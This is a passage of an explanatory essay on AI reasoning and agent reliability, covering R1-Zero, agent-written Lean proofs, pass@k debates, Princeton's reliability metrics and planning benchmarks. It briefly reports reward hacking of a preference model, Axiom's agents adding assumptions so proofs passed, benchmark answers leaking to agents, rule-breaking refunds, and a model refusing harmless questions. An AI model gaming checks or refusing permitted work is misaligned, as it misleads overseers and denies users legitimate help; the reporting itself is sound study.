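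DeepSeek called the first model it trained this way R1-Zero. The researchers skipped the usual stage of training on worked examples and rewarded only correct answers, apart from a small reward for separating the reasoning from the answer. Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of 16 answers to each problem. Its chains of thought grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. In one example, it stopped partway through an equation, wrote "Wait, wait", and started again. It also mixed English and Chinese within a chain of thought. DeepSeek corrected this in R1 by training it on some examples of readable reasoning and rewarding it for keeping to one language.

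These scores are ordinary now, nearly two years later, but the result changed the argument by showing that a reward for right answers was enough to make a model write long, self-correcting reasoning. It did not show that the model looks ahead. A policy trained on results could still be a very good reflex, which LeCun calls the fast mode. Better evidence against the reflex explanation comes from tasks too long and unusual for a reflex to handle.

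### Three large projects in mathematics

Supporters of this view also cite the growing length of the tasks agents finish, their progress in unfamiliar games and their results on paid freelance work. An advantage of mathematics is that a computer can check the outcome. The next three projects all ended with a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every logical step.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit, and the question was one of the Millennium Prize Problems. In September 2026, OpenAI proved in its paper *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* that it could, for a fluid under a smooth outside force. The proof, which is more than 116 pages long, builds an approximate flow, corrects it order by order, and then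 adds oscillations to deal with the remaining error.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how staff and agents shared the work. Staff gave all the open Millennium problems and some easier ones to an internal model more capable than the company's GPT-6 Astra. They asked some groups of agents to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove the opposite. After about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents had settled a similar question about fluids without viscosity. Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and put the new result in their prompts. Staff later used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. A group of roughly 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the start, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write it in Lean and verify it. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages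 on this problem alone. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) puts the cost in the millions of dollars.

The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit. He says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw that work before its release.

Quanta Magazine describes the agents as autonomous but under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. That seems fair, because people decided where to concentrate the effort and carried ideas between groups, and both are part of planning. OpenAI does not explain how the agents in the winning group divided the proof among themselves. Still, it is hard to call the proof approximate retrieval, since there was no finished proof to retrieve. The agents started from an approach that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa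 had developed, as Scientific American reports, but turning a known approach into a long proof of something new takes many choices that have to fit together. The Lean check does not explain the success either, because OpenAI says the Lean work came after the agents had found their proof.

Anthropic's project produced a fuller record of how agents organise a long job. The agents' task was to formalise Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which meant rewriting it in Lean without the gaps that a human reader fills in, so they already had an argument to follow. Anthropic reports that dozens of Claude agents did this in 11 days in August 2026, proving about 29,500 intermediate theorems in 13 million lines of code.

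Several early attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that members of Columbia University's DAPLab (2026) built with two collaborators. Prove2Me keeps a shared graph of mathematical statements, which served as a plan that no single agent had to remember. An agent that cannot prove a statement directly can split it into smaller ones, and other agents can then see which pieces are ready to work on.

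The agents changed this plan as they learned more. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* includes extracts from their reasoning. On the third day, one agent pointed out a mistake in another's argument, and the second agent checked it, agreed and dropped its planned route. On the fourth day, an agent found that a lemma another had expected to take a few days depended on a theorem estimated to take months. It looked for a shortcut but found one that covered only a special case. Agents also usually checked that a statement was true before others tried to prove it, which exposed several false ones early. Their forecasts could be poor. On the morning of the fifth day, the shared plan still allowed one to three weeks for the rest of one major part, but the agents finished it that evening.

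Adjustments like these meet the definition of planning, since the agents predicted where a route would lead and changed course as a result. However, Claude chose most of the extracts itself, around important moments, so they don't show how often agents missed such problems. People contributed little mathematics during the run. They wrote the one-line statement of the theorem in Lean and sometimes set priorities. The agents adapted 106 files from earlier formalisation projects. Lean and two independent programs checked the result, and one of the independent programs confirmed that the agents had proved the theorem as mathematicians state it.

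According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who leads a community effort to formalise the same proof, thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the result but a great deal about formalisation. As evidence about planning, then, the result concerns the organisation of a very long job when the general approach is already known.

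Anthropic later tested how much the platform and the human direction had mattered. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reports that 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without Prove2Me or human direction. They had ordinary tools, a shared code repository and a database for claiming tasks and leaving notes. One agent assigned work to the other 999. The team used a third as many output tokens as the first project and wrote a proof one-seventh as long. But Anthropic had given it a sketch of the proof, 59 intermediate milestones and 47 lemmas from the earlier proof. Anthropic therefore supplied the top level of the plan, and the agents worked out how to get from one milestone to the next.

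The company Axiom Math chose a much longer proof, that of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Mathematicians published the proof in more than 500 articles totalling about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days and produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean.

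机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, describes how the work was divided. Axiom drew up a route with 108 milestones and about 380 tasks, and agents claimed tasks from an issue list like the public ones programmers use. Some agents broke theorems into parts, while others searched for existing results, wrote proofs, reviewed statements or merged the code.

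Early on, agents repeatedly made a task easier by adding an assumption. The article compares this to proving that a heavy lorry can cross a bridge safely, assuming that the piers are strong enough. Lean accepted the proofs because they were valid under the added assumptions, and Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines that depended on them. On 13 October, the agents wrote code all day but completed only one of the planned stages. The remaining tasks were too large, and the agents could not tell how much closer each new proof brought them to the goal. Staff had to restore the overall plan by dividing the work into smaller tasks and requiring agents to explain how the parts would combine.

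The agents did better when the published mathematics was wrong. They found a counterexample to a step in a 1986 argument by John Walter, so the project needed another way to prove the same theorem. Axiom consulted the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, and the main idea came from a theory Solomon had proposed in 1976. The agents then formulated and proved a new result that filled the gap, although Axiom's mathematicians later found a shorter argument that did not need it.

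In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report that Lean's kernel, the core program that verifies proofs, checked every logical step. The kernel cannot check whether the definitions match what mathematicians mean by them. So far Axiom's own team has reviewed the definitions, and outside mathematicians can now examine them in the published code.

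### Does the training add ability or draw it out?

None of the three projects shows which stage of training made the difference. Reinforcement learning can only reward attempts that the model already produces. It might therefore teach a model to more often use abilities it learned in pretraining, without adding new ones.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by comparing pretrained "base" models with versions that had gone through reinforcement learning. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem that a model solves with probability p on each independent attempt, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, the same formula as for repeated rounds of LLM-Modulo, so a small p becomes a large pass@k when k is large. Take an invented test of two problems, in which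 training makes a model very good at the first and useless at the second:

| Model | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5% | 2% | 3.5% | 96% |
| Trained | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is far better for anyone who wants one answer, but the base model can solve more of the test.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. Two other trained models began nearly 30% ahead of their base models on AIME problems but eventually fell behind. Results were similar on coding and visual problems.

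A base model could reach a right answer by luck after bad reasoning, so the researchers read the chains of thought for the hardest solved problems. On GSM8K, the school word problems, the base model produced at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of the 25 such problems it had solved. On AIME, it did so for five out of six, leaving out an ambiguous case. Its correct answers to the hardest AIME questions also tended to be long and to reconsider earlier steps. This weakens DeepSeek's suggestion that reinforcement learning created these habits. By contrast, Yue and colleagues found that training a model on the output of a stronger one could widen the range of problems it solved.

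This only partly supports Kambhampati's view. If Yue and colleagues are right, models trained only to predict text could already reason validly about hard problems, which counts against the claim that prediction cannot produce such reasoning. But the base model's rare successes fit Kambhampati's view that a language model guesses and needs a checker, since someone has to find the one right answer among 128.

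Making good steps more likely can also have a large effect. Suppose a task needs ten correct steps in a row. A base model that gets each step right 30% of the time will finish about once in 170,000 attempts, while a trained model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish about once in three. Training added no step that the base model couldn't already do, but it made the whole task feasible in practice.

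Researchers at Nvidia replied later in 2025 with *ProRL*, short for prolonged reinforcement learning. They trained a small model for much longer than usual on mathematics, code, logic puzzles and other tasks, and periodically reset the reference copy of the model. On some tasks, the trained model solved problems that the starting model failed on every attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model was weak. On some mathematics tests where it was already strong, the researchers found little or no increase in the range of problems the model could solve, much as Yue and colleagues had.

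*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) partly reconciles the two findings. It uses artificial problems so that the researchers know exactly what the model saw in pretraining. Reinforcement learning raised pass@128 when pretraining had left room for improvement and the training problems were just beyond what the model could already do reliably. This may be because, under the advantage formula, problems that the model always or never solves provide no signal.

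The order of problems may matter for the same reason. Suppose a problem needs two skills and the model manages each 1% of the time. It will manage both about once in 10,000 attempts, so a group of 16 attempts will almost always contain no success, and the model will learn nothing from it. If easier problems first raise each skill to 50%, the model will manage both a quarter of the time, and 99% of groups will contain a success. Whether that is a new ability or a new combination of old ones depends partly on how "new ability" is defined. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (June 2026) argues that the ability is new and credits a curriculum, a planned sequence of training problems.

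By 2026, the dispute had moved from whether reinforcement learning ever widens the range of problems a model can solve to under what conditions it does. The evidence comes mostly from small open models. Yue and colleagues suggested that longer training and many turns of interaction with an environment might overcome the limit they found. The leading companies train agents in both ways. However, outsiders cannot repeat the comparison on the model that solved Navier–Stokes, because OpenAI has released neither that model nor its base version.

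### Where success is slow or hard to check

The developers of these methods accept that they work best when a program can score an attempt quickly. DeepSeek's training run for R1-Zero used 512 attempts at each of 10,400 steps, about 5.3 million in all. Scoring that many attempts is practical when a program only has to compare a number with an answer key, but it would not be if each score meant waiting a month to see whether a business decision had succeeded.

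At Axiom, even Lean fell behind the agents' output, because a change to a basic theorem could require Lean to recheck everything that depended on it. Engineers fixed this by having the agents share results that Lean had already confirmed. Prove2Me stores statements and proofs in separate files partly to avoid this problem.

For tasks without an answer key, developers can train a second model to predict which responses people would prefer and use its scores as rewards. DeepSeek did this to make R1 more helpful in general conversation, but not for reasoning tasks, because it had found that large-scale training taught the main model to exploit the second model's flaws. To avoid the same problem, it used preference scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage. R1-Zero, which was trained only on checkable problems, remained weak at writing and at answering open-ended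 questions. For a task such as preparing a negotiation, the cheapest way to judge millions of attempts is to use another model of the kind whose flaws DeepSeek's main model learned to exploit.

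## The view that agents are capable but not dependable

In the Lean projects that Anthropic and Axiom ran, a wrong step did little harm because Lean rejected it and the agents tried something else. An agent that issues refunds or edits a company's records often gets only one attempt, and nothing checks the result before it takes effect. Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and their colleagues at Princeton University accept that agents can do difficult work, but argue that average success, the figure most tests report, is a poor guide to whether an agent can work unsupervised.

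In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) distinguish what an agent can do (its capability) from how consistently, robustly and predictably it does it (its reliability). They take their idea of reliability from industries where failures are dangerous. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for instance, aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours and requires flight-critical software to run the same way every time. In *New Paper*, a blog post about the research, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan write that the AI industry has neither good tools for measuring reliability nor a good definition of it.

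### Two agents with the same average

Suppose agents A and B attempt the same 100 tasks many times, and each succeeds in 80% of its attempts. Agent A has an 80% chance of success on every task, while agent B always solves the same 80 tasks and never solves the other 20.

The average cannot separate them, but repeated attempts can. Pass@5 is the chance of at least one success in five attempts, as in the comparison of base and trained models. Its counterpart, pass^5, is the chance that all five succeed. For a task with success probability p and independent attempts, it is

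pass^5 = p⁵

For Agent A, pass@5 is 99.97% and pass^5 is only 33%. For Agent B, both are 80%, because repeating a task never changes the outcome. Rabanser and colleagues also use a measure called outcome consistency, which is the average over all tasks of

(2p − 1)²

It is 1 for a task that the agent always or never solves and 0 for a task that it solves half the time. Agent A scores 0.36 and Agent B scores 1.

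Agent B's owner can find the 20 hard tasks, give them to a person and let the agent do the rest unsupervised, while Agent A needs supervision on every task. But Agent A is the better choice if a sound checker is available, because five attempts at a task will almost certainly include a correct one.

Researchers don't know p, so they estimate it from the share of successful runs, which makes agents look steadier than they are. With K runs, the expected score is (2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K, so Agent A would score about 0.49 after five runs. An agent that succeeded at random half the time would score 0.2 instead of 0. The preprint's formula was worse because it gave a task zero unless every run had the same outcome. Rabanser and colleagues corrected it after four readers pointed out the mistake.

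### Four dimensions and twelve metrics

Rabanser and colleagues looked at how aviation, nuclear power, car making and industrial process control define reliability, and found four recurring dimensions. They devised twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is best.

| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average of (2p − 1)², with p the share of runs that succeed |
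| Consistency | Mix of actions | 1 minus the average difference between runs in how often each type of action occurs |
| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 minus the average share of edits needed to turn one run's sequence of actions into another's |
| Consistency | Resources | exp(−v), where v is the average variation in cost, time and calls, relative to their means |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, divided by normal accuracy, up to a maximum of 1 |
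| Robustness | Environment | The same ratio after changes such as reordered data fields or new date formats |
| Robustness | Prompt | The same ratio after paraphrasing the instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Of all pairs of one success and one failure, the share in which the agent was more confident about the success |
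| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the average of (confidence − outcome)², with success as 1 and failure as 0 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| Safety | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of the tasks in which it breaks one |

Calibration and discrimination are easy to confuse. If an agent that reviews code gives every warning 70% confidence, and 70% of its warnings are right, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which warnings to check. The Brier score penalises both poor calibration and poor discrimination.

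The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic in the other 1%, such as deleting a production database. They also accept that people don't always want consistency, since a brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would score well but be of little use.

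Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, from early 2024 releases to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, working with files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service, and in its airline tasks the agent talks to a customer and changes bookings or issues refunds. They used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24.

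Each agent attempted each task five times. Where the model supported it, the researchers set the temperature to zero, which removes the deliberate randomness in choosing tokens. Small differences between runs still arise from rounding and from the way servers group requests. For the robustness tests, GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of every instruction, the harness injected faults with a probability of 20%, and the researchers changed the names and formats that the tools used. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence. A language model then judged whether the agent had broken any rules, such as the requirement to verify a customer's identity.

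### What improved and what did not

Accuracy rose much faster than reliability over the two years of model releases. Princeton University's online dashboard, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, lists the exact scores. The table compares five models on the 26 airline tasks. Its data come from Princeton's pages *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the equivalents for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, and *Provider* for Google.

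| | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% | 71.8% | 80.8% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Order of actions | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Prompt robustness | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
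| Compliance | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.97 |

Calibration and compliance improved most. Claude 3 Haiku, from early 2024, broke a rule in nearly two-thirds of its tasks, while GPT-5.5 did so in about 6%. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation across models. Most agents also handled failing tools and changed formats well, though some still did worse when a request was paraphrased.

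Consistency changed much less. GPT-5.5 was almost four times as accurate as Claude 3 Haiku, but its outcome consistency was only 0.07 higher, partly because a weak agent can be consistent by failing every time. Outcome consistency rose more, by 0.20, from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, but the order of actions became less stable, so the combined consistency score rose only from 0.74 to 0.78. Someone who wants a refund handled correctly will care more about the outcome than about the order of the database queries, so for that person the combined score understates Google's progress, though an auditor might see it differently.

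GPT-5.5 answered 62.8% of the questions on GAIA correctly, according to Princeton University's *Agent* page for the model, and Princeton's *Benchmark* table for GAIA lists its outcome consistency as 0.60. With five runs, a question scores 1 if all runs agree, 0.36 if one differs from the other four, and 0.04 if they split three to two. An average of 0.60 therefore means that GPT-5.5 got at least two-fifths of the questions right in some runs and wrong in others.

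Discrimination, which measures how well a model's confidence separates its correct answers from its wrong ones, improved on τ-bench in most recent models but not on GAIA, where some got worse. Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, discrimination on GAIA fell from 0.75 to 0.57, close to the 0.5 that random confidence would give. Calibration, which measures how closely confidence matches the overall rate of correct answers, rose from 0.71 to 0.79.

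Accuracy and overall reliability are hard to compare because their scales differ. An agent that failed every task and gave itself no chance of success would score 1 for both outcome consistency and predictability. On GAIA, one agent got 25.7% of questions right and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 76.2%, yet both scored 0.82 for overall reliability. Averaged over both benchmarks, reliability scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.87. A rise from the lowest score to the highest covers more than half the distance to a perfect score, though it looks small beside the growth in accuracy. The individual metrics are better evidence than the overall trend, and they support the more limited conclusion that agents have become better behaved and better calibrated, but their results still vary too much from run to run.

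### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) found a related weakness in newer models, using much easier questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, they gave 18 models 544 questions that most people can answer in a minute or two. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change details such as names or layout but keep the same logic.

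Each model answered every question six times without tools. If c of the six answers are correct, the chance that four answers drawn from them are all correct is

pass^4 = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from c. A model that is right five times out of six has a single-try score of 83%, but its pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%. Kelly and colleagues multiply the pass^4 of the four questions in a family to get the chance that 16 answers in a row, four to each question, are correct.

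| Model | One answer | Four answers to one question | Sixteen answers across a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

Claude Opus 5.5 is less than 7 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single answer and more than 29 points behind on sixteen. (Refusals to answer harmless questions account for 4.4 points of its shortfall.)

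These figures include both questions that a model always fails and questions that it fails only sometimes. If a model always solves three questions in a family and always fails the fourth, its sixteen-answer score for that family is zero, even though it gives the same result every time. Kelly and colleagues attribute roughly half of the average shortfall to questions that a model failed in all six attempts and the rest to variation between attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra's results hardly vary. Its chance of getting at least one of four answers right is 97.9%, and its chance of getting all four right is 97.5%, so on these questions it behaves much like Agent B.

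It is still hard to guess which questions a model will fail. When one of the 12 best models failed anything in a family, it usually had trouble with exactly one question and answered the other three correctly every time. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. How hard people found a question does not help much either, since models scored 89% on the original questions that all four human testers solved and 93% on those that one tester missed.

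Errors in visual perception, including many miscounted objects and misread directions, accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high reasoning effort, its sixteen-answer score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. In 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise, missing the detail the researchers had changed. Kambhampati's retrieval account predicts this sort of error, but it explains only a small part of the failures.

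The scores do not measure how often models fail on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had got wrong. Individual human testers answered 90.8% of the final original questions correctly, and the researchers did not ask them to answer each question sixteen times.

### Whether greater capability would solve the problem

Rabanser and colleagues distinguish reliability from capability because two agents with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways. One objection is that agents will become reliable simply by becoming more capable, since an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent. The researchers reply that this is true only at perfect accuracy, which current agents are far from reaching on realistic tasks.

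For consistency, the objection is stronger than that answer suggests, because the possible variation shrinks well before average success reaches 100%. At an average of 80%, pass^5 can be anywhere from 33%, as for Agent A, to 80%, as for Agent B. At 95% it must be between 77% and 95%, and at 99% between 95% and 99%. Outcome consistency is at least 0.81 at an average of 95%, and at least 0.96 at 99%. These limits partly explain why GPT-6.2 Astra is steady on easy questions.

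The argument applies less easily to other aspects of reliability. An agent with 99% success on a benchmark may do worse when a customer phrases a request in an unexpected way, and a high average doesn't limit the damage from the remaining 1%. Even a low failure rate produces many errors at high volume, since an agent that handled 10,000 refunds a week at 99% would get 100 of them wrong. People also give better agents harder work, which lowers the success rate again. For example, the longest task an agent can complete with 80% success is shorter than the longest it can complete with 50% success. More capable agents are therefore dependable on more tasks, but there are always harder tasks where they succeed only some of the time.

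### Two benchmarks, one harness each

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks cover only a narrow range of what agents do. The airline set is so small that a single task accounts for almost 4 percentage points of accuracy. Results also vary by benchmark. GPT-5.5's overall consistency was 0.84 on the airline tasks and 0.61 on GAIA, which is more open-ended. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, a 2026 survey, warns that the ranking of agents can change with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulty and the judge. It also recommends testing whether an agent that acts on outside systems can recover from mistakes and stay under control, neither of which the twelve metrics measure directly.

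Mistakes in a benchmark can make an agent look unreliable. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an accuracy of 52.8% and a predictability score of 0.56 on all 50 of the original airline tasks, compared with 71.8% and 0.78 on the 26 tasks without such mistakes. The model had seemed overconfident partly because the answer key marked some of its correct answers as wrong.

The harness also caused problems. When the Princeton researchers checked the one they had used for GAIA, they found that agents could get the answers from a stored file or from websites that hosted copies of the benchmark, and that a missing software component had made agents fail every task with an Excel spreadsheet. They fixed these problems for the final version of the paper. But they tested only one harness per benchmark, and a different one can change the result considerably. The same group's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that Claude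 Opus 4.5 did much better on the CORE-Bench benchmark after the researchers switched to a harness that uses Claude Code, and better still after they corrected some grading errors. Rabanser and colleagues have not yet run their reliability tests with Claude Code or Codex.

Newer models have so far only partly changed this result. The preprint covered models up to January 2026, and the final version added GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and two Gemini models. The researchers again found large gains in accuracy and small gains in reliability. On GAIA, they found GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 no more reliable than their predecessors. Anthropic, by contrast, says users report confidently giving Opus 4.7 their hardest coding work, including work that used to need close supervision. Both may be right, since GAIA contains little of the software work that Anthropic describes. However, user satisfaction is weaker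 evidence of consistency than repeated runs of the same task, because few users have an agent repeat a task it has already finished.

The Princeton tests do not include the GPT-6 models or Claude Fable 5.2. *Humanity's First Exam* does, and its results suggest that variation between runs can shrink quickly. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7% on sixteen answers, up from 49.7% for Fable 5.1. But the exam tests short questions answered without tools, while rebooking a passenger requires an agent to get a series of steps right. The finding that consistency has hardly improved is well supported for agents up to mid-2026, but it has not been tested on the strongest agents since then.

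### What a human reviewer changes

How reliable an agent needs to be depends on how its output is used. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish assistance, where a person reviews the work before it takes effect, from automation, where the agent's output is the final action. They argue that this distinction explains why coding assistants spread widely despite their imperfect reliability. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable for automation.

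The arithmetic is simple. If the agent succeeds with probability p and the reviewer catches a share d of its failures, the share of tasks that end in an uncaught error is

(1 − p)(1 − d)

If the agent succeeds on 90% of tasks and the reviewer catches 90% of its failures, 1% of tasks end in an uncaught failure. Without the reviewer, the agent would need to succeed on 99% of tasks to do as well. A test suite can do part of the reviewer's job, as in the login repair.

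Using an agent saves much time only if checking its work is much quicker than doing the work. Checking is usually much quicker for a short piece of code with good tests, but a careful check of a long legal analysis may mean repeating most of the research.

An owner could save time by reviewing only the cases where the agent is unsure, but how well this works depends on the agent's discrimination. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 requests, gets 200 wrong, and a person checks the 200 in which its confidence was lowest. With perfect discrimination, the person would see every error. If the agent's confidence were unrelated to its success, the person would see about 40 errors and miss the other 160. Gemini 3.5 Flash, with a discrimination score of 0.52 on the airline tasks, is much closer to the second case, even though it was the more accurate of the two Gemini models in the comparison. Its owner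 would have to check nearly every request or accept most of the errors.

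## Whether models can solve formal planning problems

When the agent in the login repair proposed its first edit, an observer could not tell whether it had worked out the edit's consequences or recalled a common fix. Formal planning problems make this easier to investigate because they include a full description of what each action requires and changes. Researchers can therefore generate new problems, disguise familiar ones and have a program check every step of an answer.

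### Stated rules and an automatic check

Researchers usually write these problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL. One file describes the possible actions, and another lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. In Blocksworld, a hand that holds one block at a time can pick a block up from the table, put it down, stack it on another block or unstack it. Stacking looks like this in PDDL:

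```
(:action stack
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y))
  :effect (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x) (handempty)
               (not (holding ?x)) (not (clear ?y))))
```

The hand can stack x on y only if it is holding x and y is clear, meaning nothing is on top of y. Afterwards, x is on y, x is clear and the hand is empty. The last line removes the two facts that are no longer true.

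A state is the set of facts that hold at one moment. If pre(a), add(a) and del(a) are the facts that action a requires, makes true and makes false, then

γ(s, a) = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a), provided that pre(a) ⊆ s

This is γ from Nau's definition of planning, written out in full. If s lacks a required fact, there is no next state and the plan fails at that step.

The three-block problem from Kambhampati's argument, with C on A, B beside them and a goal of A on B on C, takes six actions:

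| Step | Action | Facts required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | C is on A, C is clear, the hand is empty | The hand holds C, and A is clear |
| 2 | Put down C | The hand holds C | All three blocks are on the table |
| 3 | Pick up B | B is on the table and clear, the hand is empty | The hand holds B |
| 4 | Stack B on C | The hand holds B, C is clear | B is on C |
| 5 | Pick up A | A is on the table and clear, the hand is empty | The hand holds A |
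| 6 | Stack A on B | The hand holds A, B is clear | A is on B, and B is on C |

VAL, the standard checking program, works through a plan in the same way. If it reaches an impossible action, it reports the step and the missing fact.

Three blocks can be arranged in 13 ways, five in 501, and ten in about 59 million, so trying every arrangement soon becomes impractical. Classical planners use heuristics, rough estimates of the distance to the goal, to choose which states to explore first.

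These tests don't measure whether a model can discover the rules, which is one part of planning. The prompt gives the model γ, so a good score shows that the model can apply known rules and find a route to a goal.

### From GPT-4 to o1

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) tests language models on problems from Blocksworld and a parcel-delivery domain. Its best-known part has 600 Blocksworld problems, each with three to five blocks. Given one solved example before each problem, GPT-4 solved 34.3% of them. InstructGPT-3, an earlier model, solved 6.8%. Another part gives the model a state and a list of valid actions and asks for the resulting state. GPT-4 was right 31.8% of the time. This result is arguably more damaging, because the task requires no search, only working out the effects of a few actions in order. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reports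 that on average only about 12% of GPT-4's plans ran without error and reached their goals.

PlanBench also includes Mystery Blocksworld, which disguises the problems by replacing the names of actions and facts with misleading words or random strings. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) compared how models of the time did on the original and disguised versions of the same 600 problems, without a solved example.

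| Model | Ordinary names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 59% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 63% | 0.8% |
| o1-preview | 98% | 53% |

The first four models behave as Kambhampati's retrieval account predicts. Language models translate well between formats, but GPT-4 scored only 10% even when the prompt explained how to translate the disguised words back into ordinary Blocksworld.

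OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, did better than earlier models. It solved more than half of the disguised problems, and 37.3% after the researchers replaced the misleading words with new random strings, which it could not have seen in training. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati had described earlier models as approximate retrievers, but wrote that o1 seemed to have been trained as an approximate reasoner.

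o1-preview was still unreliable. It solved 23.6% of 110 larger problems, which had 6 to 20 blocks and needed at least 20 steps, and those it solved were mostly ones with shorter solutions. The researchers also made 100 problems impossible by adding a contradictory condition to the goal. The model recognised 27 as impossible, returned an empty plan for 19 and wrote a full plan for 54. When problems used random names, it also declared 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible.

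The cost was also high, at about $42 per 100 problems compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all 600 problems on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), a follow-up study, concluded that o1 was a significantly better but still fallible source of candidate plans, and that an outside checker was needed to guarantee the plans were correct, as in LLM-Modulo.

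### Frontier models against competition winners

By 2025, problems with five blocks were too easy to separate the best models from classical planners. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The largest Blocksworld task had 477 blocks, and some tasks had known solutions of more than 1,000 steps.

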